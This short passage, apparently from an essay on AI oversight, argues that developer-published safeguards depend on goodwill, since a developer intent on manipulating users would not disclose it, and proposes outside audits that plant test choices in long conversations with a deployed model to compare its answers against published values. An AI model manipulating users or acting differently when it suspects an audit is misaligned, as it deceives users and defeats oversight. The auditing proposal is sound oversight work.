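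These measures depend on developers being willing to follow them, and a developer who wants to manipulate users has no reason to disclose it. Outside checks would help. An auditor could insert choices like the novelist's at several points in long conversations with a deployed model, then compare the model's answers with the values its developer has published.
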